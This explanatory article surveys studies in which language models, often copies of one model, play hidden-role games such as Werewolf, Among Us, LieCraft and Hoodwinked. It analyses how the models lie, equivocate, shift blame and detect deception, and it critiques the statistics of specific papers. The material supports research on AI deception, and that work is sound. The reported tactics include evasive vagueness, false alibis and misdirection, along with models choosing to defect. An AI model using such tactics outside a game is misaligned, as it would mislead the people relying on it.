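# Deception and lie detection among copies of one model in hidden-role games

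## Hidden-role games in which the players are copies of one model

In a hidden-role game, players hold secret roles and at least one side gains by concealing its role. The best known is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in 1986 while studying psychology at Moscow State University. It is also called Werewolf, after the theme Andrew Plotkin gave it in 1997. A small group of players knows who belongs to it, and the rest have to find out by talking and voting.

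In recent years, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play hidden-role games. Often all the players are copies, or separate running instances, of a single model. One copy plays the werewolf and denies it, while other copies try to work out who is lying. Researchers can then test whether the model lies better than it catches lies, and whether the liar or the listener benefits from both being the same model.

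### A round of Werewolf

In an example game with seven players, Boris is the werewolf, Ana is the seer, and Carla and the other four are plain villagers. A computer program moderates the game and tells each player its own role.

At night Boris secretly kills Carla. Ana may investigate one player that night, and she privately learns what Boris is. In the morning the moderator announces Carla's death, and the six survivors discuss it. Suppose Ana says that she is the seer and that Boris is the werewolf. Boris can reply that he is the real seer, and that he investigated Ana and found that she is the werewolf. The four villagers have no private information to help them decide whom to believe. Then everybody votes, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. If Boris leaves, the village wins. Otherwise another night begins, and under the usual rule the werewolves win as soon as the villagers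 no longer outnumber them.

A deceiver is a player, like Boris, whose role requires concealment. An informed player, like Ana, is on the honest side and has private evidence about roles. Her evidence helps the village only through disclosure, which means telling the others what she knows in a way that persuades them.

Researchers vary these rules considerably. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) adds a guard who can protect one player each night and a sheriff whose vote counts one and a half times. Other games differ more. In a murder mystery such as O'Gara's *Hoodwinked* (2023), the killer has to strike in a room where others may be present, so an innocent player can learn who the killer is by seeing the murder. In Avalon, nobody dies. Players choose teams for a series of missions, which secret evil members can sabotage, and some special roles come with extra knowledge. Diplomacy,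 a board game about seven European powers, has no secret roles, but players conceal whether they mean to keep the promises they make in private negotiation.

### What copies share

Copies of one model share the same weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine which words the model is likely to produce after a given text. The copies therefore have the same knowledge, including whatever the model learned about Werewolf from its training text, and the same habits in how readily they accuse, how they phrase a denial, and what they treat as suspicious.

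Such habits can be easy to spot. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) includes a transcript of a game in which one trained model plays all the villagers. They repeat their seer's speech word for word and then vote out a werewolf. The villagers could see the speech, so they didn't arrive at the same words independently. But once training gives the model a tendency to echo the seer, every villager has it, because they all share the same weights.

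Copies of one model in the same game receive different information. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025), a study of a four-player version of Mafia, prints the text that each player receives. The rules are identical for everyone, and only a few lines of private memory differ. The killer's memory records whom it killed, the detective's names the killer, and the villager's records only that somebody was found dead. The game engine in *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) also keeps a separate store of messages for every player. It delivers each message to everyone, to one team or to a single player, so a werewolf's night-time vote never reaches a player on the village side.

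Two copies with the same prompt can also make different speeches, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and then draws one at random. A higher setting for temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often. Costa and Vicente set it to 0.7 for nearly all their models, and O'Gara used 1 for discussion statements.

One model can lie to itself in these games because the private lines of the prompt give the speaker information that the hearer lacks. No hidden channel connects the copies, but their shared weights might still help either side. A villager copy can consider what it would say as the werewolf, and because the same weights produced the werewolf's speech, this ought to help it recognise a lie. The werewolf copy can also consider which story it would believe itself, which ought to help it choose one that the other copies will believe. The set-up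 doesn't determine which advantage is larger.

Players are usually not told that the others are copies of the same model. The prompt that He and colleagues publish gives a player its name, goal, secret and the conversation so far, but does not identify the other players' models. In a separate experiment, they had a model write strategy advice based on games against itself. Only the instructions for that task, given after the games were over, disclosed that each player had been "an independent instance of you". Costa and Vicente identify the other players by first name alone, and O'Gara's sample prompts refer to "a ruthless killer and 2 other innocent players". A copy might guess from the style of a speech that the speaker is the same model, but games with such prompts test only the effect of being copies, not of knowing it.

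### Who sits where

Researchers fill the seats in three ways. In an all-same game, copies of one model take every seat; *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a model on Werewolf this way. In a crossed game, copies of one model play one side and copies of another model play the other. He and colleagues ran a tournament of crossed games among ten models, in which each pair played both side assignments equally often. At a mixed table, different models fill the seats regardless of side. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) assigns a model to each of eight Werewolf players and counts each model's wins separately for good and werewolf roles.

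Games that mix different models are useful for ranking them by how well they play with and against a variety of others, but reveal little about the reasons for the ranking. A model playing a villager may win because a different model on its team played better.

All-same games are the only games in which every lie passes between copies, so nothing can replace them for testing whether copies fool each other. But they have a different weakness, because their win rates combine a model's skill at lying with its skill at detecting lies. If a model's werewolves win 60% of such games, the model may be a good liar, or a mediocre one that is easy to fool. When GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, played both sides of He and colleagues' Werewolf game, its werewolves won 37% of the time. That may reflect the villagers' skill at detection rather than weak deception by the werewolves. In the tournament's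 crossed games, villagers played by GPT-5-mini cast 77% of their day votes for a werewolf, against 16% for villagers played by the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B.

Crossed games separate the two skills. Keep the village fixed and change the model behind the werewolves, and any difference in the result comes from the werewolves' play. Keep the werewolves fixed and change the village, and the difference comes from the village. With two models, A and B, there are four possible pairings, two all-same and two crossed, and together they also allow a test of whether sharing weights matters in itself. Write *L* for the log-odds of a werewolf win, that is, the logarithm of the win probability divided by the loss probability. Let the first letter after it stand for the werewolves' model and the second for the villagers'. Then the quantity of interest is

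*s* = ½ (*L*AA + *L*BB − *L*AB − *L*BA).

Each model's skill as a werewolf is added once and subtracted once in this sum, and so is its skill as a village. The game's built-in balance also cancels. If skills add up on this scale, the remainder is the effect of facing one's own copies, which is positive if it helps the werewolf and negative if it helps the village.

However, these experiments could easily miss small advantages for the liar or the listener. O'Gara played 50 or 100 games per pairing, and Costa and Vicente played 100. With 100 games in each of the four pairings and win rates near one half, *s* has a standard error of about 0.2, so an effect must move a win rate from 50% to at least about 60% to be distinguishable from noise.

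### What random voting would give

A win rate also depends on the rules, so it means little without the chance level, which is the win rate expected if the players voted at random.

Go back to seven players and one werewolf, with a kill every night and a vote that falls on each living player with equal probability. The first night leaves six players, so the first vote removes the werewolf with probability 1/6. With probability 5/6 it removes a villager instead. The second night takes another villager, four players remain, and the second vote finds the werewolf with probability 1/4. If that vote fails too, the third night leaves the werewolf facing a single villager, and the werewolf wins on equal numbers. The village therefore wins with probability

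1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 37.5%.

This calculation follows the model in Migdał's *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010). Migdał gives a reason to use random voting as a baseline. Villagers in the majority can always force a random vote by agreeing on a lottery, and werewolves can force one by behaving exactly as villagers would. So if speeches and votes carried no information about roles, neither side could do better than chance. A village that wins more often than it would under random voting has learned something about roles, perhaps from the discussion or from its seer.

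Small changes in the rules greatly affect the village's chance of winning. In Migdał's version, a coin toss decides the last vote when one villager and one werewolf remain, whereas under the equal-numbers rule the werewolf wins automatically. With the coin toss, the same seven players give the village a 68.75% chance. If the equal-numbers rule stays and two of the seven players are werewolves, as in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, the village must find a werewolf at both votes. Its chance is then 1/3 × 1/4, or about 8.3%, ignoring the guard. Adding villagers does not always help the village. In Migdał's games, which start by day, a lone mafioso wins 37.5% of the time among four players and 40.6% among nine, because an odd number of players favours the mafia.

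In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games with two werewolves among eight players. The paper lists the players by role, not by model. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The 70% win rate is not by itself evidence that the werewolves lied well, because they would win about 77% of such games if a random player left after every discussion. The comparison is rough, since in *WOLF* a doctor can save victims and a vote without a majority removes nobody.

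### Lies, omissions and mistakes

The moderating program has a record of every role, so it can determine whether a claim such as "I am the seer" is false, but not why the player made it.

A lie is a statement that the speaker has reason to think false and makes in order to be believed. When Boris says that he investigated Ana, he is lying, since his prompt assigns him the werewolf role. An omission leaves out something true that would change the hearers' minds. Honest players also omit things, as when a seer withholds a result for a day to avoid becoming the next victim. A mistake is a false statement made without intent to mislead. Language models make many mistakes, such as confusing two players or misremembering a vote, and a villager's mistake can look just like a werewolf's lie.

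Agarwal and colleagues divide deception more finely, into omission, fabrication (inventing something wholly false), distortion (exaggerating, playing down or reframing something true) and misdirection (drawing attention to something else). Misdirection can consist entirely of true statements, in which case a program that checks statements against the record will miss it.

To judge intent, researchers look at private reasoning, the text that a model writes before it speaks and that the other players never see. In the Werewolf set-up of *Game Arena* (2026), each reply has a private field for reasoning and a public one for the message or vote. *WOLF* uses similar private notes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a werewolf who notes that Emma is defending it and is probably a villager, and who tells the table that Raj's hesitation is suspicious. The note is good evidence of a plan because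 the werewolf wrote it where no opponent could read it, and because it shows that the werewolf was tracking what others believed while directing their suspicion at another player. A player who had merely mixed up two names would not have written such a note.

Private reasoning is limited evidence, however, because it is more text from the same model and may not show what produced the speech. A model may also mislead without writing down a plan, so innocent-looking private reasoning does not prove that a statement is honest.

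Asking players to label their own statements also causes problems. In *WOLF*, werewolves marked 56 of 74 statements (76%) as deceptive, and villagers, who have nothing to hide, marked 107 of 150 (71%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the villagers' figure to hedging and cautious omissions, and concede that asking for self-evaluation may itself shape behaviour. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a variant with a third faction, villagers marked fewer than 5% of their statements as deceptive. Villagers have much the same reasons to be honest in both games, so the gap probably comes more from the models and the wording of the request than from how much the villagers deceived. Self-labels are therefore a poor standard for measuring lie detection, because a listener who correctly trusts an honest villager is scored as wrong whenever that villager has labelled its own statement deceptive.

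## What deceivers say and which lies the other players catch

A werewolf can lie outright, as Boris does when he claims to be the seer, or stay vague and say that nobody knows enough to vote yet. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, examined whether language models with something to hide more often lie outright or stay vague. They used a text version of Among Us, a video game in which a few impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. Crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks, while impostors try to kill them. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote to eject somebody. The crew wins by ejecting every impostor or finishing all the tasks, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as remaining crewmates.

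Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 all-same games, with Meta's open model Llama 3.2 in every seat. Each of 11 line-ups, of four to eight players, played 100 games. The players produced 34,882 usable utterances, too many to sort by hand, so Google's Gemini labelled them. In a check of 50 utterances, two human coders agreed with each other on the kind of deception 73% of the time, and Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

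Gemini sorted deceptive speech into three kinds. Falsification is saying something the speaker knows is false, as when an impostor claims to have been in the medical bay after killing someone in another room. Concealment is leaving out relevant facts. Equivocation is using vague or noncommittal language that is technically true but misleading, as when an impostor says it was somewhere near the scene but didn't really see what happened. Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. Gemini could not classify the rest.

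These categories do not include honest speech, and Milkowski and Weninger compare them across roles, crewmates included. An innocent crewmate who saw little and says so vaguely could therefore count as equivocating. The result is good evidence that Llama 3.2 rarely invents facts in this game, but weaker evidence that its impostors mislead by being vague. (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who built another Among Us sandbox in 2025, looked for deception in a model's internal activations instead of its words.)

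Impostors also sounded much like everyone else. About 98% of all utterances were directives, which ask listeners to do something, such as check a room together. Statements of fact, including alibis and denials, made up 1.7% of what impostors said and 0.5% of what crewmates said. These figures are not very reliable, because Gemini labelled the whole set three times and gave the same label each time to only 40.9% of utterances. If each run had labelled 98% of the utterances as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94%, so at least one run must have labelled them very differently.

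Milkowski and Weninger also report that deception rises under pressure. Games with more ejections contained more equivocation, with a correlation of about 0.57, and slightly more falsification and concealment, which they interpret as impostors becoming more evasive as suspicion grows. If they measured deception as a count per game, as they did in their analysis of winning, a simpler explanation is that games with more ejections contain more speech of every kind, because every ejection requires a meeting and each survivor must speak at every meeting.

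None of this deception was reliably linked to winning. The odds of winning did not change with each extra equivocation, and falsification appeared to lower them only by an amount well within the noise. The numbers of impostors and ejections predicted the winner much better. This is less surprising in Among Us than it would be in Werewolf, because a crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying a liar.

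Milkowski and Weninger suggest that the preference for vagueness comes from training. Developers train chatbots on human feedback that penalises outright falsehoods but may tolerate or even reward hedging. Testing this would require comparing the model with others that had less of that training, but their experiment used only one model.

### Choosing to deceive

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial test because it compares ordinary models with versions altered to refuse fewer requests. The models play a five-player card game, also called LieCraft. Before each of three missions, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator, who helps the mission, or a defector, who sabotages it. Defectors learn what everyone else chose. The players then play cards, discuss the results, and decide whether to continue or to stop and accuse somebody. In the main experiment, five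 different models played each game, so none faced a copy of itself.

LieCraft can test whether a model would choose to deceive, which Werewolf cannot do because it assigns the roles. Of the 12 models tested in LieCraft, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to defect least often, in about 5% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, in about 80%. Gemma 3 27B defected in 47%, and the other nine models each defected in 11% to 31%.

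The story around the game also affected how often models defected, so a single figure for a model's willingness to lie leaves out a lot of variation. Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions with identical rules, set in places such as a hospital, an insurance company and a police force. Claude 3.7 defected 24% of the time in the fantasy version, and 26% in a version about criminals where the roles are reversed and defecting means going along with undercover police. In each of the other eight, it defected at most 2% of the time. Gemma 3 27B never defected in the insurance version but defected 88% of the time in the policing version.

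Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. But they gave defectors a higher expected score to compensate for the risk of being caught, so a model that defects may just be trying to win, especially in the fantasy version. Defection rates in the realistic stories are better evidence of willingness to deceive, though the model is still choosing a role under rules that openly permit deception.

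Olson and colleagues had GPT-4o sort defectors' speech into outright falsehood, omission, influence (swaying the others without an outright falsehood) and shifting blame. Outright falsehoods made up 9% of successful deceptions in one model, 1% in another and none in the remaining ten. Nine models relied mainly on influence, both Gemma 3 models relied entirely on shifting blame, and Claude 3.7 used influence and shifting blame about equally. This agrees with the Among Us result and extends it to many more models, but counting only successful deceptions omits any outright falsehoods that failed.

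The altered models shifted towards outright falsehood and omission. This would be expected if safety training discourages plain lies but not subtler deception. However, the altered models were also worse at achieving their goals in the game. If the alteration damaged their general ability, that alone could explain why they lied more crudely.

### Deceiving by movement

In the studies so far, players deceive with words. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, rebuilt Among Us in Minecraft's three-dimensional world, where an impostor can also deceive through its actions, such as pretending to work on a task, following a victim until nobody is watching, or walking away from a body without reporting it. Their first experiment had 192 matches, each with two impostors among eight players. GPT-4.1-mini played every seat in half of the matches, and Qwen3.6-27B played every seat in the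 other half.

Ahn and colleagues read 48 game logs and listed 23 kinds of deceptive act. Qwen3.6-27B, which was also one of the two models that played the games, then labelled the remaining matches. To help it judge actions, the game software had impostors attach a private line to many of their moves, stating the move's purpose.

Ahn and colleagues' figures for speech are almost the reverse of Milkowski and Weninger's. Of 4,492 deceptive acts in speech, they classed 4,124 (92%) as falsification and 62 (1.4%) as equivocation. The two studies used different models, and half of Ahn and colleagues' impostor set-ups included a prompt that explained deception tactics with worked examples. The definitions also differ. Ahn and colleagues count an impostor's counter-accusations as falsification, and these make up more than a third of the total. If an impostor says, "Red was acting strangely, let's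 vote for Red," one coder could reasonably call it a false accusation and another a vague remark. The two studies therefore don't establish how often models lie outright, because the count depends heavily on whether an insincere accusation is a lie.

Movement correlated more strongly with winning than speech did. The number of kills made while avoiding witnesses correlated with impostor victory at 0.43, and fleeing after a kill did at 0.41. The highest correlation for any kind of speech was 0.21, for turning a target's own words against it. False alibis had no correlation with winning. Part of the difference comes from the game's rules, because impostors win mainly by killing, and a count of careful kills is partly a count of kills. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some acts on their list may reflect competent play as much as deception.

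Crews won 105 of the 192 matches, 98 by completing missions and only 7 by voting out the impostors. No crew won by voting when GPT-4.1-mini played. Either the impostors' lies worked very well, or the crews could make so little use of meetings that the lies hardly mattered. Matches in which impostors had to stay silent at meetings would help distinguish these explanations.

The software around a model also affects the result. When Ahn and colleagues changed only how the crewmates stored memories and made plans, the win rate of GPT-4.1-mini impostors fell from 60% to 25%, although the same model played every role. The models needed considerable help with movement, too. In ten trial matches where impostors had only a first-person view, they killed nobody, so in the main experiment all players received a map showing the others' last known positions.

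Another 1,152 matches paired 12 models in every combination, mostly as crossed games. The three models that won most often as impostors faked tasks 12.6 times per match, compared with 1.9 times for the three that won least, though this comparison involves only six models. Among the successful impostors, two Gemini models relied mainly on acting like crewmates, while Kimi-K2.5 relied more on false statements at meetings.

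### How suspicion follows a statement

Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize in *WOLF* that models improve faster at deceiving than at detecting deception. Their evidence includes *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), a simulation in which, by their account, a GPT-4 model deceived others well but was easily deceived itself. They note that Curvo did not label individual statements, so his results cannot show which lies the listeners missed. *WOLF* adds these labels.

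Suppose that Boris is a werewolf in *WOLF* and tells the table that he is the seer. He then privately records whether his statement was deceptive, how confident he is of that label, and which of the four types it belongs to: omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. An honest self-label here would be fabrication. Every other player privately judges the same statement and gives it a suspicion score *s* between 0 (full trust) and 1 (certainty that it is deceptive). The program combines this score with the listener's earlier suspicion of Boris, *D*:

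*D*new = 0.7 × *s* + 0.3 × *D*old.

Suppose the suspicion that Dora, a villager, has of Boris is 0.40, and she scores his false claim at 0.90. Her suspicion rises to 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75. If Boris next makes a harmless remark that she scores at 0.20, it falls to 0.14 + 0.225 = 0.365, lower than before he lied. Agarwal and colleagues intend one suspicious remark to raise doubts that only a repeated pattern will settle. With a weight of 0.7, however, the latest two statements determine 91% of the value, so one harmless remark can cancel most of the effect of a lie that a listener has noticed.

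Agarwal and colleagues measured detection by comparing the listeners' verdicts with the speakers' own labels for their statements. They report an overall precision of 72% (the share of flagged statements that were deceptive) and an overall recall of 48% (the share of deceptive statements that listeners flagged). They conclude that the players are cautious, usually right when they suspect a lie but likely to miss many.

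High precision is easy to achieve when most statements are labelled deceptive. The paper's table of verdicts covers 1,711 judgments, of which 1,228, or 72%, concern statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. A listener who flagged statements at random would have a precision of about 72%. The players flagged 915 statements and were right about 702 of them, a precision of 77%. They flagged 57% of the statements labelled deceptive, but also 44% of those labelled honest. Overall, 57% of their judgments were correct, compared with the 72% they would have got right by calling every statement deceptive.

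The suspicion scores were not much better. A randomly chosen deceptive statement had a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one about 55% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agarwal and colleagues also report Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the suspicion score and the truth, so lower is better. The players' Brier scores were between 0.26 and 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every statement a suspicion of 0.5.

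Self-labels are unreliable, as the honest villagers' labels showed, so the comparison here uses roles instead. At the end of the games, villagers were on average less suspicious of werewolves (46.0%) than of the doctor (51.7%) or the seer who had been investigating on their behalf (53.7%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute the suspicion of the honest doctor and seer to their caution in speaking. The seer did attract less suspicion after revealing its results (48.5%) than before (57.2%).

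One result suggests that detection improves as a game goes on. Average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in early rounds to 62% in late ones, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. The 62% figure is hard to reconcile with the table of final suspicions, where no listed role suspects werewolves by more than 59%. Only long games reach the late rounds, so the rise may also partly reflect differences between long and short games.

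*WOLF* also shows how listeners responded to each type of statement, as labelled by the speaker.

| Speaker's own label | Share of listeners who flagged it | Average suspicion | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 57.5% | 61.9% | 129 |
| Not deceptive | 51.4% | 57.1% | 426 |
| Misdirection | 45.5% | 54.6% | 51 |
| Fabrication | 40.1% | 51.7% | 28 |
| Distortion | 35.5% | 50.3% | 76 |

In Agarwal and colleagues' table, listeners flagged omissions most often and flagged fabrications less often than statements the speaker considered truthful. This contradicts their written claim that omissions often go unnoticed while listeners catch fabrications more reliably. A possible reason for the pattern in the table is that an omission tends to sound evasive, whereas an invented fact can sound like useful evidence. But there are only 28 fabrications, and the speakers chose the labels, so the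 table is weak evidence about which lies models catch.

### Inconsistencies in WOLF

*WOLF* reports inconsistent statement counts. Its abstract gives 7,320 statements in 100 games, but its results section gives a total of 324 and an average of 32.4 per game. At that average, 100 games would contain about 3,240 statements, and 324 statements would fit ten games. The counts in the table of deception types add up to 710.

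If the tables do describe only ten games, the results are much less precise than they appear. The reported 70% werewolf wins, 10% villager wins and 20% unfinished games could come from seven, one and two games out of ten. But Agarwal and colleagues also report 12 to 13 minutes per game and roughly 21 hours of computing, which fits 100 games. They may have run all 100 and built some tables from a subset.

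The rates of deception do not match either. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. The results section gives a self-labelled rate of 69.4% across all players, the table of roles gives 76% for werewolves, and in the table of types 40% of statements are deceptive. The summary row for detection lists 52% accuracy, 72% precision and 48% recall, but the counts in the same row work out to 57%, 77% and 57%.

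The players detect lies poorly with or without these corrections, since both the printed and the recalculated rates are close to chance. But the paper does not name any model, so the result cannot count as evidence about copies of one model.

### Identifying mafiosi from a transcript

A researcher can avoid self-labels by testing whether a reader can identify the deceivers. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) did this with 35 games of Mafia. Ten copies of GPT-4o played each game, two as mafiosi and eight as ordinary townspeople, and each copy decided when to speak. The reader was GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model that did not play. It received the daytime conversation and votes, but not the roles of eliminated players, and had to name the two mafiosi.

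For comparison, GPT-4-Turbo also read 28 games between people whom other researchers had recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. It read every game several times, with the transcript ending after a different day each time, which made 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones. It named at least one mafioso correctly in 52% of the model transcripts and 59% of the human ones, and both in 8% of the model transcripts and 13% of the human ones. Random guessing would find at least one in 38% of the model games and 40% of the human games, which had slightly fewer players on average.

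Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people in this setting, but the gap in the reader's accuracy, about six percentage points, is smaller than its standard error. That error would be about seven points even if every transcript came from a separate game. On the first day, the reader was right 31% of the time for models and 46% for people. By the fourth day the gap had reversed, with 7 correct out of 9 for models and 5 out of 8 for people. Kao and colleagues also say that the reader consistently did better than chance, but it did worse than chance on the first day of the model games.

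The model games also had much longer conversations. An average model game contained about 269 messages of 110 words each, or roughly 29,500 words, while an average human game contained about 73 messages of six words each, or roughly 430 words. Kao and colleagues considered whether the long transcripts might have lowered the reader's accuracy, but rejected the idea because accuracy rose as the reader received more days of play. Each extra day adds evidence as well as words, so the rise doesn't rule out a harmful effect of length.

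Even if the gap between human and model games were clear, the lower score for model games could mean either that GPT-4o lies well as a mafioso or that it accuses the wrong people as a townsperson. In the explanations that Kao and colleagues print, GPT-4-Turbo relies heavily on whom the other players accused and voted for, so it would benefit if human townspeople suspected the right players more often. A fairer test of lying would give GPT-4-Turbo only what the mafiosi and townspeople say about themselves, with the accusations and votes removed.

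### How long a deceiver stays hidden

A deceiver usually has to keep misleading the others for a whole game. Bauer (2025) measured this with the board game Secret Hitler in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, a master's thesis at the University of Göttingen. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and a player with the role of Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round the players elect a president and a chancellor, who secretly choose one policy from a random draw of cards. A fascist who enacts a fascist policy can blame the draw. The fascist side wins by enacting six such policies, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor after three.

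In each game, one language model played against four older-style programs. These programs choose their actions from a reputation score they keep for each player, and a language model writes their chat messages. No game was played entirely among copies of one model. After every round in which the tested model was a fascist or Hitler, Llama 3.3 70B read what that model had said and done and guessed its role.

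Bauer scores the judge's guess about a deceiver's role as 1 if it is "liberal" or "unknown", 0.5 if it confuses fascist with Hitler, and 0 if it is correct. Bauer calls the average of these scores the Deception Retention Rate. For the models Bauer tested, the rate fell during the game as the judge gathered evidence. The high starting rate is weak evidence of skill, because the judge often answered "unknown" in early rounds, which counts as a complete success for the deceiver.

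Models that reason at length before speaking did worse than the others. Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B sometimes revealed their private reasoning in the public chat, where the judge could read their plan. One cause was a length limit that cut the reasoning off before its closing marker. These leaks are partly a software fault, so they don't show that such models are bad at inventing a cover story. Olson and colleagues found that small models, with up to 20 billion parameters, struggled with LieCraft, and that some announced that they were defectors.

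R1 Distill 70B was easier to identify than Llama 3.3 70B but won more often. It won 97.0% of its games as Hitler and 59.3% as the fascist, the best results of the five models in both roles, while Llama won 84.6% and 33.3%. The opponents' reputation scores depend on observed actions such as the policies a player enacts, so leaking a plan into the chat would have done R1 Distill little harm. Bauer adds that Hitler's best strategy is to behave like an agreeable liberal, which comes easily to a model trained to be helpful. Opponents that acted on what they read in the chat would probably have used the leaks against R1 Distill.

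Llama 3.3 70B's success at staying hidden may mean that it concealed its role well, or that the judge, another instance of the same model, found speech like its own unusually credible. Showing the same transcripts to a judge from a different model family would help distinguish these explanations.

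## Whether discussion helps the killer or the group

Discussion lets a witness tell the others who the killer is, but it also lets the killer deny it. O'Gara measured both effects in *Hoodwinked* by having copies of one model play the game with and without discussion.

### The rules of Hoodwinked

In the sample games that O'Gara prints, four players start in a locked house with a hallway, a bedroom, a bathroom and a kitchen. One of them is the killer. The other three must find a key, which may be in either of two hiding places in each room except the hallway, and use it to escape. A game runs as follows:

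1. On each turn, the program tells each player which room it is in and who else is there, and offers a numbered list of actions. Players can move or search a hiding place, and the killer can also kill anyone in the same room.
2. After a murder, the program announces the death to all the survivors, but it names the killer only to players who were in the room.
3. The survivors speak in turn, once each. A statement can have at most 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 35 to 40 words of English.
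4. The survivors vote simultaneously. The player with the most votes leaves the game, and everyone learns who voted for whom.
5. Play continues until the group banishes the killer or no innocent player remains in the house.

Games without discussion skip the third step.

In one sample game, Bob kills Tim in the kitchen. Bob's prompt listed only Tim as present, but Sally presumably walked in on the same turn, and she tells the others that she saw the murder. Bob answers that he was in the hallway the whole time and that Sally is shifting the blame. Lena, who saw nothing, says that the killer must be Bob or Sally. She votes with Bob to banish Sally, and two turns later Bob kills Lena.

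Lena had the deciding vote, which will be common in a game of this size. When one of three survivors is a witness, the witness should vote for the killer and the killer will probably vote for the witness. Without discussion, the third player has to guess between them, so the group banishes the killer half the time. Discussion helps the group if players like Lena believe the witness more than half the time and the witness still votes for the killer. If nobody saw the murder and each of the three survivors votes at random for one of the other two, the group banishes the killer only a quarter of the time.

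### Games with and without discussion

O'Gara ran this comparison in 2023 with two OpenAI models that have long since been replaced. When GPT-3.5 played every seat, the group banished the killer in 32% of 100 games without discussion and 43% of 100 games with it. When GPT-3 Curie, an older and weaker model, played every seat, the rate rose from 33% without discussion to 55% with it. If Curie also played 100 games of each kind, its gain is about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. The gain for GPT-3.5 is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so chance could more easily explain it.

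To separate the effect of the killer's lies from the effect of shared evidence, O'Gara looked at how individual innocent players voted. An eyewitness already knows who the killer is, so if discussion makes its vote less accurate, the cause should be deception. A non-witness can learn from what the others say, but the killer can also mislead it.

Curie's eyewitnesses voted for the killer 82% of the time without discussion and 70% of the time with it. GPT-3.5's eyewitnesses always voted correctly in both conditions. Non-witnesses voted more accurately after discussion with both models. O'Gara reports a gain of 22 percentage points for them but doesn't say which model it applies to.

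Suppose a witness, a non-witness and a killer vote, and the killer leaves only if both innocent players vote correctly. Without discussion, Curie votes correctly 82% of the time as the witness and 50% as the non-witness, so the group succeeds in 0.82 × 0.5 = 41% of votes. Discussion lowers the witness's accuracy to 70%, so it must raise the non-witness's to at least 0.41 / 0.70 = 59%, a gain of about nine points, for the group to do as well as before.

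That damage is uncertain, however. Across all his games with discussion, O'Gara counts about 1.4 murders per game, about a fifth of them with an eyewitness. At those rates, 100 games would contain fewer than 30 witnessed murders, so a fall from 82% to 70% would be about the size of its standard error. Curie also voted wrongly 18% of the time when nobody had said anything to mislead it. A discussion makes the prompt longer, and a weak model might lose track of what it saw even if the killer said nothing deceptive. Games in which the killer had to make a neutral remark would test this.

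In most discussions, no player had witnessed the murder, so eyewitness testimony is unlikely to explain the non-witnesses' 22-point improvement. The innocent players may have worked out who had been near the victim, or the killer may have given itself away in what it said. In the second case, discussion would help the group even when nobody has evidence to share, because the killer lies badly.

### Four killers against four groups

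O'Gara also ran games with discussion for every pairing of four models. The models were GPT-3 Ada, GPT-3 Curie, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, listed from weakest to strongest on standard academic tests. One model played the killer and one played all the innocent players. The table gives the percentage of games in which the group banished the killer. Results are in bold where the same model played both sides.

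| Innocents' model | Killer: Ada | Killer: Curie | Killer: GPT-3.5 | Killer: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | **32%** | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| Curie | 40% | **56%** | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | **43%** | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | **26%** |

Ada and GPT-4 have similar all-same results, at 32% and 26%, but the rest of the table shows that they play very differently. GPT-4's innocents banished Ada's killer in 66% of games, while Ada's innocents banished GPT-4's killer in only 25%. Ada is weak in both roles, and these weaknesses partly cancel when it plays against itself. The table's crossed games can also be used to test whether killers fare differently against their own copies, which is covered in "Whether copies see through each other better than other models do".

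O'Gara's best-known result is that the more advanced model was the better killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. It was worse in five, and in the remaining one GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tied at 43%. Each comparison is between two killers in the same row of the table, so the innocents' model is the same for both. The four killers make six pairs per row, and the four rows give 24 comparisons. With Curie as the innocents, the group banished Ada's killer in 40% of games and GPT-3.5's in 12%, so the more advanced model did better. But the group banished Curie's killer in 56% of games, so Curie did worse than the less advanced Ada.

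The improvement was between the two generations of models and not consistently within them, so the count of 18 successes makes it look steadier than it was. In 16 of the 18, a killer played by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did better than one played by Ada or Curie. Curie did better than Ada in only one row, by four points, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in only one, by 20. Averaged over the four rows, groups banished killers played by Ada in 53% of games, by Curie in 61%, and by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in about 30%. The 24 comparisons are also far from independent, because each cell of the table appears in three of them.

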